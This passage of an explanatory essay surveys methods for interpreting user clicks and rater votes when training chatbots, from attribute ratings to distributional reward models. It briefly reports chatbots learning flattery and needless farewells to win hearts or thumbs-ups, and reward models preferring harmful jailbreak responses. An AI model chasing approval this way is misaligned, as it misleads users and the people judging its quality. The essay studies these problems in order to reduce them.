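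Refusals also scored only −0.05, but the formula probably explains most of the difference from Movva and colleagues' 31 points. If one response refused and the other didn't in only 10% of pairs, a strength of −0.05 would mean that raters picked the refusal in just a quarter of those pairs. Looking at the two parts of the score separately makes rare but serious problems easier to find.

Findeis and colleagues also compared types of rater on MultiPref. Wordiness had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, a company that replaces its expert raters with a language model would get cheaper votes but a somewhat stronger bias towards long answers. The researchers add that a trait can correlate with people's choices even if nobody meant to reward it.

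### Checks that test the explanation

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, borrow a list of checks from educational testing, where researchers have long worried about exams measuring the wrong thing. They ask whether the available buttons can express what the company cares about, and whether people mean what the designers assume when pressing them. They also compare the measure with separate evidence, such as survey answers about what users value, and examine the effects of relying on it in a product. If more users complain or leave after a company starts promoting whatever earns clicks, the company has reason to doubt its interpretation of the clicks.

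Changing the button's label is a direct test of what clicks measured. Suppose a company randomly shows half of its users a button labelled "Well written" and the other half an unlabelled thumb. If, with the thumb, responses that go along with the user get twice as many clicks as responses that question the user, but only 1.2 times as many with the label, then the plain thumb was attracting clicks for something other than the writing. Stroud and colleagues' "Respect" button worked this way for some political comments. The test can't show what any one person meant, and it needs a lot of traffic because clicks are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 0.10% to 0.11% of messages, a company would need about 1.6 million messages for each version of the button.

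With paid raters, the company can repeat some items and change the question's wording on half of the repeats. If raters make the same choice 68% of the time when the question stays the same and 55% of the time when it changes from "better" to "more accurate", the 13-point drop comes from the wording. The other 32 points of inconsistency would have happened anyway.

One can ask raters for their reasons, but the answers need checking too. Some of Community Alignment's raters had written down why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations and had a language model compare each with the four features active in that pair of responses. The explanation matched at least one of them in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. So the explanations contain information, but about two in five matched none of the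 active features. The explanations were often brief, and people are often poor at describing what swayed them. A sensible company would treat the reasons as guesses and test whether they predict the same people's next choices.

### Asking for separate ratings

Collecting clearer judgments from the start would be easier. With attribute ratings like HelpSteer2's, raters judge one quality at a time, much as users of two-vote forums vote separately on agreement and approval. Coyne points to earlier experiments in which ratings of separate aspects made better training data than overall ratings.

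A halo effect may limit the benefit of separate ratings. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, which could be because the same responses tend to be good in both ways, or because raters let one overall impression decide both scores.

Having different people rate different attributes would help to tell these apart. Suppose that two people's helpfulness scores for the same responses correlate at 0.7, and so do two people's correctness scores. Then even if the two qualities were identical, we could expect one person's helpfulness scores to correlate with another person's correctness scores at no more than 0.7. If they correlate at 0.65, the qualities do go together, with an underlying correlation of about 0.65/0.7 = 0.93. If they correlate at only 0.4, the underlying correlation is about 0.57, and much of the 0.94 comes from raters letting their impression of one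 quality influence their score for the other. This test would still miss a halo effect that all raters share, such as a preference for neat formatting.

The extra questions take time, and splitting them between people takes more raters. The answers also can't show a distinction that the form leaves out, so a company that cares about framing has to include a question about it, such as "Should the response have checked anything the user took for granted?"

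### Reasons after a click

Users won't fill in five scales, but a product can offer a short menu of reasons after a thumbs-up: "accurate", "well written", "agrees with me", "just saying thanks". It should save the thumb first, so that the rating still counts if the user closes the menu. Many of Frik and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea, but interviews can't show how many busy users would choose a reason. Written comments give more detail but are rarer, even among the keen users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed.

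People who give reasons may also be unrepresentative, just like people who vote. Suppose that out of 10,000 thumbs-up, 6,000 are for quality and 4,000 are thanks. If 5% of the quality group give a reason but only 1% of the thankful group do, the company gets 300 reasons about quality and 40 about thanks. It would conclude that 88% of its thumbs-up are for quality, when the true figure is 60%. Asking a small random sample of clickers, and making the question hard to overlook, would give fewer answers but a less misleading percentage.

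A menu also has to cover the reasons people have for clicking. If it offers only "accurate", "helpful" and "clear", a user who clicked to say thanks will pick one of those or close the menu.

### Different treatment for different questions

Coyne would go beyond separate ratings and give each dimension its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes, depending on which of the three roles fits. For example, the company could decide its chatbot's tone itself and leave questions about medication doses to people who know about medicine.

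Coyne's most surprising case is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne would still let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should refuse, because that decision raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

A better formula for combining votes can't separate their meanings, because choosing the wrong raters or asking the wrong question distorts the votes before they are counted. Running several pipelines costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give tone relative to accuracy. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them, and that the designers or a representative group can choose them. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't tell a company what the weights should be.

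### Teaching raters which question to answer

A company can try to make raters answer the question that the model assumes, instead of adapting the model to the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In the game, a car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. People learned these rules and then compared short clips of the car.

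A rater asked "Which path do you prefer?" may pick the clip that earned more points or the one that shows better decisions, measured by how far each move fell short of the best one available. A car that collects coins while wandering away from the goal may earn more points despite making worse decisions. A chatbot user's thumbs-up can be ambiguous in a similar way. One user might give it because the council removed the fence, and another because suggesting a tape measure was sensible advice, whatever the council did.

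Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conditions. People who saw each clip's points, or its shortfall from the best moves, tended to choose according to the number shown, but no real company has those numbers. Teaching people to work out one of the two quantities also had a clear effect, with 10 people in each group. When the researchers trained people on the driving game and then tested them on a new one, the lesson about points carried over, but the harder lesson about shortfalls didn't. People taught the harder lesson also reported more trouble concentrating.

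Rewording the question was the easiest approach and the least effective. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already leaned that way. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to expected results instead shifted choices significantly towards the quality of decisions. Designers should test a new wording before relying on it.

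Training raters to follow a rule didn't always produce a better reward model. After the training about points, people followed that rule more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly. The groups were tiny and the game had a known right answer, so the experiments are better evidence that people can learn to answer a specified question than that the method would work for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking raters to judge both outcomes and decisions, and storing the answers separately. In their example, judging by outcomes teaches a model that winning a lottery beats losing, while judging by decisions teaches it not to buy the ticket.

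### Predicting a spread of scores

When the clicks already exist and nobody recorded the criterion, the reward model can at least represent the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning. Instead of one score per response, the model predicts a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that A wins is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

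where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, as before. A response that some raters love and others reject should end up with a large spread, and more data won't shrink it, because the spread stands for differences in how people judge and not for a shortage of votes. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two camps with nobody in between.

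The spread can reveal that a dataset mixes criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. It was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness votes and 0.77 for its harmlessness votes, but 0.53 for the two together. Nobody had told the model that the combined data contained two different tasks.

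It can also make the chatbot more cautious. Suppose the cautious reply to the fence request has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.3, and the accusing letter has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 1.0. The letter has the higher mean. But if training uses a pessimistic score, the value that only 1% of judgments would fall below, the reply gets 1.0 − 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.30 and the letter gets 1.2 − 2.33 = −1.13. These are the results of doing this with the combined votes:

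| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, using the pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the pessimistic score, since the new models did worse than the ordinary one when they used the mean. Pessimism makes sense for jailbreaks, where one of the two criteria is avoiding harm. It would be a bad rule for poetry, because it would mark down any poem that some readers love and others can't stand. The method also can't identify the criteria. Engineers can use a large spread to find which responses to read, but they still have to work out what people disagreed about.

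### Anchoring the clicks to a clearer signal

Another approach uses one signal with a fairly certain meaning to interpret the rest. Milli and colleagues tried this with Twitter notifications that recommend tweets. People could open a notification, reply to the tweet or favourite it, among other actions, but nobody knew how strongly each action indicated value. People could also press "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody presses this on something they value.

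In the simplest version of the calculation, suppose half of all notifications are unwanted and users press "See less often" on 2% of the unwanted ones. If they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they reply to, then 0.2/2, or 10%, of those tweets were unwanted and 90% were valued. The same division works for any other action.

When Milli and colleagues assumed that the actions were otherwise unrelated, nearly all the estimates came out negative. They found that people often open a notification to see what it is before deciding that they want fewer of them. If users press "See less often" on 2.4% of opened notifications, the simple calculation puts the unwanted share of those notifications at 120%. Once the model allowed for this habit, the estimates looked reasonable, with the valued share at 69% for notifications that people opened and 93% for tweets they replied to.

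They didn't use favourites as the anchor because favourites have too many meanings, and a thumbs-up would be a poor anchor for the same reason. For a chatbot, the anchor might be a flag for factual errors, or the answer to a direct question asked of a random sample of users. The meaning of the final number depends on the anchor, since a flag for errors gives little information about tone.

This is also the method's weak point. If users sometimes press "See less often" on good tweets because they have had enough notifications, all the other estimates shift. Milli and colleagues also had to guess how many recommendations were valuable to begin with. They checked that the results were in a sensible order, with replies counting for more than clicks, but didn't compare them with what users said they valued.

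### Asking whether a reaction is a verdict at all

Each of these models treats a reaction as some kind of judgment. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, first asks whether a reaction is a judgment at all. In the main experiments, a small language model shopped for simulated customers in an online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. A separate model decided which attempts those were by reading each customer's request and reaction, without seeing the purchase.

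An early version of this reader went straight to scoring. With polite customers, three of five runs collapsed on the first day, after the shopping model had trained on one to three failures. In one of those failures, the reader gave the top score even though the model had bought nothing, because the customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving.

The revised reader first judges whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, how good the result was. Thanks for trying, sarcasm, hedging and silence should all fail the first step, so the model learns nothing from them. On 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the old reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, while the revised reader mistook 1.0%. But the revised reader also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

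Even a much larger model has trouble interpreting sarcasm and politeness. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the training examples. It had written some of the reactions itself, on instruction, but still mistook half of the sarcastic ones and half of the politely unhappy ones for approval. The reader learned from those labels, so it relies on high confidence thresholds to keep the mistakes out.

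Four of the five runs with the new reader scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 the model reached when it learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The reader had let in hardly any failures, but it was accepting only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used true outcomes. Kongsilp hasn't established whether the shortage caused the decline.

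In another experiment, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The reader understood their thanks correctly, but 80% of the work it accepted had still failed, because no interpretation of a click can reveal what the user didn't know.

All the customers were simulated, and the guide for labelling the new reader's training data contained an example almost identical to the failure the reader was meant to fix, so the 1.0% result probably makes the method look better than it is. The method also works only on text. It could help a company decide whether a "thanks anyway" typed next to a thumbs-up should count, but it can't interpret a thumbs-up left without a comment.

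### Deciding what a click may do

None of these methods fully shows what clicks mean, so a company also has to decide how much clicks should influence the model. Training directly on them gives them the most influence. If users click a heart partly to say goodbye, the model will learn that over thousands of training steps, as happened at Meta.

The most cautious way to use clicks is to watch for sudden changes and have a person read the conversations behind them. Ambiguous clicks do little harm here, because that person can see, for example, that users were angry about an outage and not about the answers. The company should investigate rises as well as falls, since a flattering update may earn more thumbs-ups, and *CharacterFlywheel*'s team came to treat an unusually large win as a warning. This method doesn't catch false answers that users are happy with.

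Comparing the models themselves can also reveal a problem. Findeis and colleagues used their tool on two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the one tested on Arena and the one released to the public. The Arena version was wordier and more enthusiastic in almost every pair, with strengths of 0.97 and 0.95. A company could run the same comparison on a model before and after training it on clicks, and would see any jump in farewells or compliments without having to interpret the clicks.

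Clicks can also break ties. A reward model trained on careful ratings scores the candidates, and predicted clicks decide only between those within, say, 0.1 points of the best. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, so any one choice sacrifices little quality. The losses can add up if the company retrains on the chosen responses and repeats the process. After ten rounds that each lost 0.1 points, the model would be a full point worse, and raters would prefer the original 73% of the time. Measuring the margin against the original model each time would prevent that. *CharacterFlywheel* uses thumbs in a similarly limited way, as an extra score when choosing training examples.

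A third option is to keep clicks as a reward but set a minimum score for everything else. Meta instead added the rewards together when it used hearts. Suppose response A scores 1.5 for quality and 0.2 for predicted clicks, and response B scores 0.5 and 3. With half weight on clicks, A totals 1.6 and B totals 2.0, so B ranks higher despite its lower quality. If the company instead requires a quality score of at least 1.0 before it considers clicks, B is rejected. The minimum protects only what the other scores measure, so a pointless "Bye!" might still pass every test of accuracy and safety.

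The alarm suits clicks that nobody has investigated. Tie-breaking and minimum scores need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same clicks, and paid raters can supply one only if their own instructions are clear. This table compares the remedies:

| Remedy | Ambiguity it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for features that predict choices | Unknown criterion | Someone has to read the examples | Seven datasets, but features aren't motives |
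| Repeat items | Settled or wavering judgment | Extra paid ratings | Small studies; doesn't identify the criterion |
| Randomise the button's wording | What the label invites people to judge | Very large samples | One experiment on news comments, with mixed results |
| Rate attributes separately | Several criteria in one vote | More questions and raters | Widely used, but a halo effect may blur the ratings |
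| Ask for a reason or comment | Criterion, object and purpose | Few answers, from unusual users | Surveys and interviews; reasons only partly match choices |
| Treat each dimension differently | Whose standards apply | Several pipelines, and weights to choose | Mainly a philosophical argument |
| Train raters or reword the question | Which question raters answer | Fatigue, and less of the raters' own judgment | Groups of about 10 in simple games |
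| Predict a spread of scores | Conflicting criteria that nobody recorded | Pessimism also punishes harmless differences in taste | Harmful preferences fell from 25% to 13% on one dataset |
| Anchor clicks to a clearer signal | How much each action shows | Depends on the anchor and on guesses | Plausible results on Twitter, without a check against users' answers |
| Ask whether a reaction is a verdict | Thanks or politeness mistaken for approval | Discards many real approvals | Simulated customers only |
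| Use clicks as an alarm, a tie-breaker or a reward with minimum scores | Any, by limiting the damage | Less learning from clicks | Indirect, from companies' experience |
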